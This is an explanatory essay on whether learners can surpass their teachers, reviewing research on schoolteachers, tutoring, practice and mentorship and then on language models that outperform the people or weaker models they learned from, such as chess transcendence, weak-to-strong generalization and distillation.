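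The dispute has little bearing on what limits a learner, though it matters a good deal to a teacher whose job depends on the score. According to the reply, teachers themselves account for at least 86% of the differences in value-added in every estimate from New York, North Carolina and Los Angeles. Even with Rothstein's estimate of 15% bias, the effect in maths would be about 0.12 instead of 0.14, and the average pupil would reach the 55th percentile.

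The effects in adulthood are less certain. In their companion paper, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff linked the pupils to tax records and found that one year with a teacher one standard deviation better raised earnings at age 28 by about 1.3%. Rothstein found that controlling for differences between the teachers' pupils shrank the estimated long-run effects by 33–80%, depending on the outcome. With such controls, estimates based on teachers' moves were indistinguishable from zero. Chetty and colleagues reply that Rothstein's North Carolina sample is too small to settle the matter, since it is also consistent with effects larger than those they found in New York.

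All these figures compare one teacher with another. The pupils all had a teacher, a curriculum and books, and 85% of the variation in value-added was between teachers in the same school. If every teacher were equally good, teachers would account for none of the differences between pupils, even if no child could learn fractions without one. So value-added cannot measure what would happen without teachers. It also cannot measure the most a pupil could learn, because the tests cover what the school expects of that grade.

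### What a teacher knows and how well they teach

A teacher can know a subject thoroughly and explain it badly. In *The Impact of Teacher Subject Knowledge on Student Achievement*, Metzler and Woessmann (2010) isolated the effect of knowledge using data from Peru, which in 2004 tested over 12,000 sixth-graders in maths and reading and gave their teachers separate tests in the same subjects. Many small schools had only one sixth-grade class, with one teacher for both subjects. The study used the 4,302 pupils in these schools because nobody could have chosen their teacher for being better at one subject than the other.

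The researchers compared each pupil's two scores:

pupil's maths score − pupil's reading score = β × (teacher's maths score − teacher's reading score) + other differences between the subjects

The subtraction removes anything that is the same in both subjects, such as the pupil's intelligence or the teacher's enthusiasm and general skill at explaining. The coefficient β measures how much better a pupil does in the subject the teacher knows better.

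The raw value of β was 0.047. But the teachers' tests were imperfect, and subtracting one noisy score from another leaves a smaller share of real information. The two tests had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.64, where 1 would mean no random error, and a covariance of 0.424. The reliability of the difference is then

(0.74 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.424) / (2 − 2 × 0.424) ≈ 0.46

Dividing 0.047 by 0.46 gives about 0.10. The published version, Metzler and Woessmann (2012), reports about 0.09 for maths and smaller effects for reading, most of which are not significantly different from zero.

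If this maths figure of 0.09 were comparable with the 0.14 from New York, knowledge would account for about 40% of the variation in teachers' effectiveness, since (0.09/0.14)² is 0.41. The comparison is rough, because teachers in rural Peru may vary more in knowledge than those in New York. Still, it suggests that much of a good teacher's advantage comes from something other than knowing the subject better.

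*Do Smarter Teachers Make Smarter Students?* (Hanushek, Piopiunik and Wiederhold, 2019) looked for larger effects by comparing countries, which differ in how much their teachers know. It took the maths and reading skills of 6,402 teachers in 31 countries from an international survey of adults and compared each country's median with the test scores of its 15-year-olds. Teachers in Finland and Japan outscored Canadians with a master's or doctoral degree, while those in Turkey and Chile scored below Canadians with a vocational qualification. Where teachers' skills were one standard deviation higher, pupils scored on average 0.15 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.10 higher in reading.

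Countries with skilled teachers might also have parents who value education more. The researchers therefore compared maths with reading inside each country, as Metzler and Woessmann had done inside each classroom, and got an estimate of 0.11. They then replaced the teachers' skills with those of workers in 14 other occupations, and no occupation's skills were systematically related to pupils' scores. This makes it unlikely that the result merely reflects a national preference for one subject.

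The effect is modest, given that it builds up over about ten years of schooling. Raising every country's teachers to the Finnish level would shrink the spread of national averages by about a quarter. The estimated gain for the United States is a third of a standard deviation in maths.

Most pupils are probably well below any limit set by their teacher's knowledge. If most had reached such a limit, a better-informed teacher would raise their scores almost point for point, but the effects are about a tenth of that. Determining whether a learner can surpass its teacher requires a different kind of evidence, such as Simon's signing or models trained by weaker models.

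### One teacher for each pupil

Tutoring gives each pupil more of a teacher's attention. Bloom (1984), in *The 2 Sigma Problem*, claimed that pupils with their own tutor scored two standard deviations higher than pupils in an ordinary class of about 30. An effect that large would move an average pupil to the 98th percentile, and it would mean that teachers matter far more than value-added studies suggest.

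The claim rested on experiments by two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* re-examines their dissertations and finds the experiments small but well designed. Anania and Burke randomly assigned children to an ordinary class, a tutor or "mastery learning", in which a whole class also got extra tests and corrections. The children studied probability or map-making for three weeks, and those with tutors finished about two standard deviations ahead of the ordinary class.

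But the tutored children also received extra testing. Anyone who scored below 80% on a quiz in Anania's study, or 90% in Burke's, got help with the mistakes and then took a new quiz. In the third week of Anania's experiment, their scores rose by 30 percentage points from the first quiz to the second. The mastery-learning classes, which had this feedback but no tutors, finished about 1.1 standard deviations ahead of the ordinary class. More than half of the tutored children's advantage therefore came from checking and correcting their work, which a teacher can do for a whole class.

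The subjects were also new to the children, and the tests covered only those three weeks. Narrow tests can show much larger gains than broad ones. In a 1982 analysis of 65 earlier studies, tutoring raised scores by 0.84 standard deviations on narrow tests written by the researchers, but by only 0.27 on broader standardized tests. Only one of those studies found an effect as large as Bloom's. A 2020 review of 96 randomized studies found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, and none of those studies found an effect as large as Bloom's.

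*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combines 265 randomized trials of human tutors teaching up to eight pupils at a time. The average gain was 0.42 standard deviations, enough to take an average pupil to about the 66th percentile. Among American programs that used standardized tests, the gain was 0.21 in those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 in those with 1,000 or more, enough to take the same pupil to about the 58th and 56th percentiles. CommonWealth Beacon's *Tutoring effectiveness decreases as programs grow in size* reports that tutoring nearly 7,000 pupils in Nashville produced modest gains in reading and none in maths.

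Part of the decline may be statistical. Small programs often choose similar pupils, so the standard deviation within the group is small and the same gain looks larger when divided by it. But large programs also tend to have more pupils per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring, and recent studies found that schools often carry them out less well. Kraft and colleagues found a smaller decline in programs that followed a set of recommended practices. Good tutoring can evidently help more than a somewhat better classroom teacher, but schools have trouble providing it to thousands of pupils at once.

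### Hours of practice

For a person learning a skill, hours of practice are the nearest counterpart to the amount of training data. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that practice hours explain most of the difference between experts and everyone else. In a 1993 study of violin students in Berlin, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer found that the best had practised alone for an average of about 7,400 hours by age 18, the good students for about 5,300, and those training to be music teachers for about 3,400. The researchers called the most useful kind of practice *deliberate practice*, which consists of activities designed to improve particular weaknesses.

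Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, combined 88 studies with over 11,000 participants to test this. They calculated the share of variation in performance that is associated with variation in practice. The square root of that share is the correlation, which can be used to estimate the average performance rank of people who practise more than 84% of their peers. A later correction changed the shares only slightly.

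| Field | Differences in performance explained by practice | Expected percentile of someone who practises more than 84% of peers |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 69th |
| Music | 21% | 68th |
| Sports | 18% | 66th |
| Education | 4% | 58th |
| Professions | less than 1% | below 54th |

Ericsson objected to what the analysis had counted as practice, most fully in a 2019 paper with Kyle Harwell. His stricter definition requires individual training designed by a teacher, with a clear goal and immediate feedback, which excludes group sessions and ordinary lessons. When Ericsson and Harwell included only activities closer to that definition, practice explained a larger share of the differences in performance. People can also misremember how many hours they practiced years ago, which tends to weaken the correlation.

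The objection to the definition is reasonable, but accepting it makes practice a weaker test of the claim about data. Under Ericsson's definition, a good teacher has already chosen the exercises, so the hours reflect the teacher's contribution as well as the pupil's experience, much as a filtered text collection reflects its builders' work. As for memory, Macnamara and colleagues found that practice explained 5% of the differences in studies that used logs and 20% in studies that used interviews about the past. Logs are more accurate but usually cover a shorter period, so this evidence is not decisive either.

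People also differ in how much they learn from an hour of practice. Gobet and Campitelli (2007) surveyed Argentine chess players and found that one had reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice, while another had needed more than 23,000. Better coaching or better use of the time may explain some of this nearly eightfold difference, but some of it probably comes from the learners themselves.

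Practice, like teaching, can be important even if its share in the table is small. Among violinists who had all practised equally long, for example, practice would explain none of the differences. Studies of the professions can understate its importance in this way, because they compare people who have already trained for years. But the correlations may also overstate the effect of practice, because people who improve quickly have more reason to continue.

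### Mentors of scientists

Research is a better place than school to look for the influence of teachers at the frontier of knowledge, because a doctoral student in science has to find out something the supervisor doesn't know, while a school pupil learns what others already know. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, traced who had trained whom among nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. These scientists had published over a million papers between 1960 and 2017.

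One study compared students of scientists who later won a prize with students of mentors who had similar records at the time but never won one. Because the training came before the prize, the mentor's fame as a prizewinner could not have attracted the students. Those who trained with future winners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or rank among the most cited in their field.

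This difference is much larger than the one schoolteachers make, but it concerns rare honours, where a small advantage in ability can multiply the chance of success. Promising students may also have recognized the better mentor by signs missing from the records, and a prizewinner can later recommend former students for prizes. The study cannot separate the effect of such recommendations from that of better training.

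Students did best when they chose their own topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor, and students of future prizewinners were more likely than others to pioneer a new topic. Ma and colleagues think that students learn how to do and present research by working beside these mentors. If so, the most valuable thing a mentor teaches is how to find results the mentor has not found.

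## A chess model stronger than the players it learned from

A doctoral student can surpass a mentor by doing new experiments. A program that only copies its teachers has no such source of new information, so their level seems to be its limit. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of programs that learn from demonstrations, gives the standard view that designers build an imitator to reproduce an expert's behaviour and don't generally intend it to find better solutions than the expert's.

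Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models that outplayed everyone they had learned from. They started with about a billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. A chess rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and an average player has about 1500. For each of three rating caps (1000, 1300 and 1500), the researchers trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on only the games of players rated below the cap.

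The models learned as language models do, by predicting the next character of game records such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", which contained the moves and the result. The researchers gave the models no rules, no picture of the board, no player ratings and no judgement of which moves were good. A model played by continuing the text of the game, and it lost if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine.

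When the models nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability, those capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Even at 1450, that model would score about 93% of the points against the best players in its training data, by the usual rating formula. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

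Zhang and colleagues call this *transcendence*: a model trained to imitate several experts scores higher than the best of them.

### Why an average cannot win and a vote can

The result depends on a setting called *temperature*, which affects how a trained model chooses among possible outputs and leaves its weights unchanged. If the model gives a move probability p, a temperature of τ usually changes this to

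new probability = p^(1/τ) / (the sum of p^(1/τ) over all possible moves)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Below 1, likely moves become more likely, and close to 0 the model always plays its most likely move. Suppose the right move has a probability of 40% and six wrong moves have 10% each. At a temperature of 1, the model is right 40% of the time. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability, which gives 0.16 for the right move and 0.01 for each wrong one, so the model is right 73% of the time. At 0.25, it is right 98% of the time.

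At a temperature of 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best teacher. Suppose k experts contribute equally to the data in every position. The imitator's probabilities are then the average of theirs, and so is its score:

score of imitator = (score of expert 1 + … + score of expert k) / k

An average is never larger than the largest number in it. More data or longer training would not help, because the proof already assumes the model has reached the lowest possible loss.

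Always playing the most likely move avoids this limit because it works like a vote. Suppose two experts each find the right move 40% of the time. The first makes one particular mistake the other 60% of the time, and the second makes a different one. In their combined games, the right move has 40% and each mistake only 30%, so a model that plays the most likely move is always right. The researchers prove that some low temperature produces transcendence if and only if always playing the most likely move beats the best expert. In a blog post, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare this to a beginner who plays whatever move an auditorium full of weak players shouts loudest. Simon similarly turned his parents' usual signs into rules.

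A model can also outplay a single careless teacher. Suppose a player has 20 possible moves, chooses at random 90% of the time, and plays the best move the other 10%. The best move then appears 14.5% of the time and each of the others 4.5%. So the best move is the most common one in that player's games, even though the player rarely makes it.

To see where the gain came from in real games, the researchers took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. At each of the model's turns, they compared the move it played with 100 moves sampled from it at a temperature of 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

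| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was in Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average. It made little difference in most positions, but in a few it raised the chance by more than five points. Even at the lowest temperature, the model found Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time. So the model seems to have improved mainly by avoiding blunders, which weak players make at different moments, rather than by finding excellent moves.

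The model only approximates a vote among players. After about 15 moves, nearly every position is new, so there are no earlier players' choices to count. The model has to use other games to estimate what players would do, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the learner as well as the data. The model also writes its moves one character at a time. If three knight moves have a probability of 15% each and a queen move has 40%, the most likely first character is N for knight, at 45%, so the model plays a knight move even though the queen move is the most popular.

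### Mistakes that most players share

Voting helps only where the voters make different mistakes. If 55% of players would make the same mistake in a position, a model that always plays the most likely move makes it every time, while one that samples at a temperature of 1 avoids it 45% of the time. In such positions, a low temperature makes the model worse than the average player it learned from.

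Chess players share many of their mistakes. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine earlier models, each trained to imitate Lichess players of one level, from 1100 to 1900. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Mistakes that were pure accidents would be much harder to predict. In one position, the models predict that players rated below about 1500 will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move, so a majority vote among those players would choose it too.

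Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to explain why the model capped at 1500 did not improve on its players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, which a vote removes. But a player rated 2000 knows things that a player rated 1500 doesn't, so removing errors is not enough. As evidence, they looked at positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games from each dataset. People's moves in these positions varied less as the cap rose.

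That may be right, but all three models ended up near 1500, and a simpler explanation is that this is perhaps about as well as a transformer of this size can play without a board. The experiment can't rule this out, because all the models had 50 million parameters. The Maia models, which do receive the board position, give some reason to take it seriously. Anderson and colleagues report that all nine play above the level of their training games, including those trained on players well above 1500. They don't say by how much in each case, but the clearest figure is for the weakest model, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at around 1500, according to Zhang and Malach. Training a larger model on the games capped at 1500 would help to separate the two explanations.

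The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved the scores of language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that removing noise helps outside chess, but not that the models surpassed the people whose text they had learned from, since the test did not compare the two.

Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise, and they found no new abstract reasoning. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, takes up this point in *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* He sees the chess model as a better way of extracting what a group of people already knows, like averaging a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox, and not as a step towards a machine that reasons for itself. This is a fair description of voting, but it fits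 less well when a model surpasses its sources without a vote.

### Specialists who write about what they know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass the people it imitates. In *denoising*, everyone answers the same questions and their errors cancel, as in the chess experiment. In *selection*, different people know different subjects, and the model answers each question as someone who knows that subject would. In *generalization*, the model combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

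To test all three, they invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Because the world was fictional, a language model could not have learned these facts earlier. They then created simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, and trained models on paragraphs the experts wrote about those beliefs.

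For denoising, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and gave a randomly chosen wrong answer for each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near the experts' level. The number of experts mattered because a vote can't produce an answer that no expert gives. With three experts, the chance that none of them knows a given fact is 0.8³, or 51%. With ten it is 11%, and with 100 it is practically zero. Of the 100, about 20 give the right answer and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones.

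In selection, a perfect imitator can beat its best teacher even at a temperature of 1. The proof that it cannot assumes that every expert contributes equally on every question, which isn't how people write. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 50%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that perfectly imitates their combined writing scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10, or 74%. The model's score falls to 50% if they write equally about both fields, and to 26% if each writes 80% of the text in the other's field.

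Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, transcendence requires the expert who is better on a question to be, on average, more likely to write about it. In their experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular topics. With enough experts who wrote mostly about those topics, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it fell as they wrote more about other things. The limit on the model here depends on how closely the experts' writing matches what they know, which has little to do with how good any one teacher is.

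The economist Tom Cunningham had described this route two years earlier in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). He pointed out that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, because those are the people who write about them. For the same reason, it answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in October 2023 for the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed them as facts. On subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the least informed people write the most, an imitator should do worse than an average person.

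### Answers that nobody in the data knew

Denoising and selection both need someone who gives the right answer. Cunningham calls a model "super-strong" only if it beats the best person for each question. A model could beat every individual overall without being super-strong, because different people are best at different questions.

Cunningham uses a small mathematical model to show how an imitator could surpass the people it learns from. In a farming version of the model, one farmer knows that a field yields 10 tonnes with both fertilizer and irrigation, and 7 with irrigation alone. Another knows that it yields 10 tonnes with both and 6 with fertilizer alone. Neither knows what the untreated field yields. A learner with both farmers' records can work out that fertilizer adds 3 tonnes and irrigation 4, which leaves 3 tonnes for the untreated field, if it assumes that the two effects simply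 add up. The records don't show whether they do, so the learner has to supply that assumption as part of its prior.

This kind of combination is difficult for real language models. To test generalization, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert only true facts from a single topic. They then asked the trained model two-step questions that required facts from two experts. For example, one expert knew who wrote a certain film's screenplay, and another knew which award that screenwriter received. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, had learned the individual facts almost perfectly and had trained on 80,000 two-step facts, each known in full by a single expert. It answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for always naming the most common answer of the right kind. Accuracy rose to 37% when the researchers also varied the wording of the training paragraphs.

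The researchers give a reason to expect a better result. A learner can memorize every two-step fact separately, or it can store the single facts and look up two of them in turn. In this world, memorizing the two-step facts takes 80,000 entries for the training examples alone, while storing the single facts takes at most about 54,500. A learner biased toward compact storage would therefore learn to combine facts, unless the procedure for combining them took a lot of storage itself. The trained model evidently had only a weak bias of this kind. Its data contained everything needed for the answers, so it fell short mostly because of how it used the data.

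Accuracy exceeded 60% when the model could write down the intermediate step, naming the screenwriter before the award. Some expert could then answer the question at each step, so generalization becomes two rounds of selection.

Larger experiments show the same weakness. *Physics of Language Models* tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on questions whose facts were all in the prompt. For example, the prompt said that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and the model had to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year without writing any steps. Three people had known birth years, so guessing scored 33%. After training on a trillion tokens, the best models reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

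More capable models are better at answering multi-step questions without writing out the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* in January 2026 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly this way, while Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 managed 31% and 7%. One of Greenblatt's example questions is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Anyone with an encyclopedia can work this out, so the results show that models can combine facts, but not that they find answers beyond human reach.

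Cunningham describes two more routes, both of which depend on a difference between the learner and its teachers. In the first, the learner has a better prior. Suppose the training text contains centuries of astronomical observations with a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If asked whether there is a cycle, the model should answer no, as an astronomer would. But if asked to continue a record of observations, it may predict them correctly because it has learned the cycle. What the model can do would then depend on how the question is worded. Cunningham knew of no clear case in a language model. An older precedent comes from statistics, where simple formulas fitted to a few measurements have often beaten clinical experts at predicting outcomes.

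The second is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. Most people can recognize a persuasive speech but can't write one. A model trained to predict their judgements can search for text they would rate highly. In one experiment, people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings over human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham notes that the human writers may not have been trying to please the same raters. People also acted as graders in this experiment, so the model was no longer only imitating them.

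Abreu and colleagues' scheme does not cover one further possibility, which they call skill discovery. An example would be a model that invented a chess opening instead of choosing well among moves that people already play.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In April 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it did. An extreme case is having to factor a product of two primes that appears in the text. A more ordinary case is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists only had to report what happened in their experiment, but a model that has read the methods has to work out how the experiment turned out in order to predict the next words. People also revise a text over hours or days, while a model has to predict each token in a fixed and rather small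 number of steps.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human errors. Someone who can predict exactly which mistakes you will make in an argument needs to understand both you and the subject, and could probably avoid the mistakes. If that person plays you on stage, the performance will contain your errors, but the actor need not be as error-prone as you are. Similarly, a model at the lowest possible loss would reproduce its sources' mistakes when it writes as they do, but might still have the knowledge to avoid them.

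Readers discussing the essay raised two main objections. One concerned Yudkowsky's statement that a language model's task is harder than being an actual human. The critic argued that brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed that the tasks can't be ranked in that way, and said he meant the essay only to refute the idea that copying human text can never require more than human ability. The other objection was that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to how well a real model will do it. A perfect predictor of the internet would have to break the encryption in published examples, which nobody expects of a language model. Neither objection refutes the narrower claim that a model that has reached human skill can still lower its loss by becoming more skilled. Whether it does so depends on its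 size, design and training.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people read web text one token at a time and guess what came next. They were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56%. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, were no better than the rest. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so unfamiliar word fragments may have held people back.

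Models with 125 million parameters still write much worse than people. Part of their advantage over people at prediction may come from mundane knowledge, such as how often rare names occur.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tests the results-section example more directly. The test used 200 summaries of recent studies from a neuroscience journal, each paired with a version altered to give a different outcome, and the task was to pick the real one. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Among the fifth of answers for which the neuroscientists claimed the most expertise, accuracy was still only 66.2%.

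The models were not simply spotting odd wording, since they did much worse when given only the sentences that differed. Tests also found no sign that they had memorized the summaries. Either shortcut would have let them succeed without predicting anything. The models did not seem to be pooling the experts' opinions either, because the items that were hard for people were mostly not the ones that were hard for models. The correlation in difficulty between people and models was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. However, each item had only about five human answers, which makes the measure of human difficulty noisy and lowers the correlation with the models.

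Choosing between two finished summaries is easier than predicting a result from scratch. On *SciPredict* (2026), a set of questions about the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. Some of the best models beat the experts, but by a much smaller margin than in neuroscience. The experts were far better at judging which outcomes could be predicted. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models showed no comparable ability to identify which of their own answers were reliable.

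## Models taught by weaker models and by stronger ones

The chess models learned from many players, whose different mistakes partly cancelled out. If a single teacher makes the same mistake every time, nothing cancels it out, so a student can surpass that teacher only by drawing on something besides the lessons. This case matters in practice because AI developers train models to behave well partly by having people grade their answers, and people cannot reliably grade work they don't understand, such as a million lines of complicated code.

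In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human teacher with a small language model. They used models from the GPT-4 family, which shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

For each task, the researchers trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. This model was the teacher. They then gave a large pretrained model, the student, further training on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it would do with a perfect teacher. They called this last score the ceiling and rated the student by

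performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, or 75% of the gap. If the ceiling were 95%, the same student would have recovered only 43%. A low figure can therefore mean that the large model had a lot of unused ability, even if the student improved greatly on its teacher.

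| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, common sense and ethics | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best first move | near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% in some cases where teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

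Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between itself and a GPT-2-level teacher. But in chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap when trained by the same teacher. Results were worst on the third task, which is the closest to how developers train chatbots.

### Why the student doesn't copy every mistake

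The training does not reward the student for being right where its teacher is wrong. With unlimited labels, a student that minimized its loss would match the teacher exactly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the student learned in pretraining. A large model, for example, has already learned to tell a favourable film review from a hostile one. The labelled reviews only have to indicate that this is the task, which they can do even if some labels are wrong. Consistent with this, prompting the largest models with five worked examples worked about as well as training them further on many of the language tasks.

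The students copied some errors, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. A student can do this and still be much more accurate than its teacher. Take the teacher that is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If its student agrees with 95% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, the student scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 45, or 75%, and agrees with the teacher 79% of the time.

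Larger students copied fewer of the errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that one model's mistakes may be hard for another to fit when there are few labels. But when the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Banko and Brill's classifier had also improved and then got worse as it received more machine-made labels.

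Results improved when the loss included a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even where the label contradicts it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some tasks the term had little effect or made results worse, especially when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student. In chess, results improved when the small model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught a still larger one. This chain brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in predicting people's preferences.

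*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical account of when the student wins. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. When the error is the average squared difference from the right answer, the reason is geometric. Think of the teacher's predictions, the student's predictions and the right answers as three points, T, S and R. The student can easily learn only some sets of predictions, and it settles on the one closest to T. If R is also among those it can easily learn, and so is every blend of any two of them, the angle at S is at least a right angle. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

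(distance from T to R)² ≥ (distance from T to S)² + (distance from S to R)²

The bound limits the student's error to the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student is flexible enough to copy the teacher exactly, the disagreement is zero and the student does no better than the teacher.

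This result depends on the assumption that the right answers are among those the student can easily learn. Whether that holds depends on the student's prior, which for a pretrained model comes largely from its earlier data. In the paper's other results, however, the student is limited mainly by the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher therefore still has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and the student should not train for too long.

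### Weak teachers with newer models

Experiments with newer models confirm that the gap between teacher and student matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trained models to give answers that people prefer. A 7-billion-parameter student improved much more with a teacher of the same size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The student's strength mattered too, because a 3-billion-parameter teacher helped a 7-billion-parameter student more than a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher helped a 3-billion-parameter one.

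*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the method to tasks that take many steps, and let the student learn from the weak model's failed attempts as well as its successes. Students recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a ceiling model that had imitated experts. On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, a student trained with six recorded attempts outperformed the ceiling model. The "ceiling" in these studies is therefore only the result of one way of training on good examples, and a different method can exceed it.

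People may not be able to teach much more capable models this way. The student models in the original experiments had already been trained on human writing that showed the relevant skills at a high level, so a weak teacher only had to draw those skills out. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody will have written down examples of superhuman skill, so it may be harder to draw out. Future models may also imitate their human teachers' mistakes more easily, because they will have been trained on so much text about how people think.

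### How distillation works

A stronger teacher can provide detailed information about the task. In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the token that follows in the text. Its loss at each step is −Σ p log q, where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

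Suppose 70% of the writers in a text continued "7 × 8 =" with 56 and 30% with 54. A student that learns from the text gets one answer per example, so it needs about 84 examples to estimate the 70% with a standard error of five percentage points. A good teacher gives the student both probabilities in a single example. The probabilities of wrong answers also show that 54 is a much more likely mistake than 12.

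People now use "distillation" more loosely, for any training on text written by a stronger model, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Companies that sell access to a model typically don't reveal its full output probabilities, so anyone who wants to copy it from outside has to train on its text.

### Textbooks written by a language model

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, used machine-written text to train phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes short programs. They thought most code on the web was poor teaching material because much of it consists of settings or fragments that make no sense alone. They had GPT-4 grade about 100,000 samples for their value to a beginner, trained a classifier on the grades, and used it to cut 35 billion tokens of code to about 6 billion. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under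 a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

HumanEval tests whether a model can complete short Python functions from a description. The scores are the share of functions that were right on the first try.

| Model | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | Unfiltered code | 12.2% |
| 350 million | Filtered code | 17.7% |
| 350 million | Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% |
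| 350 million | The same, then exercises | 45% |
| 1.3 billion | Filtered code and textbooks | 29% |
| 1.3 billion (phi-1) | The same, then exercises | 50.6% |
| GPT-3.5, with 175 billion | Not published | 47% |
| GPT-4 | Not published | 67% |

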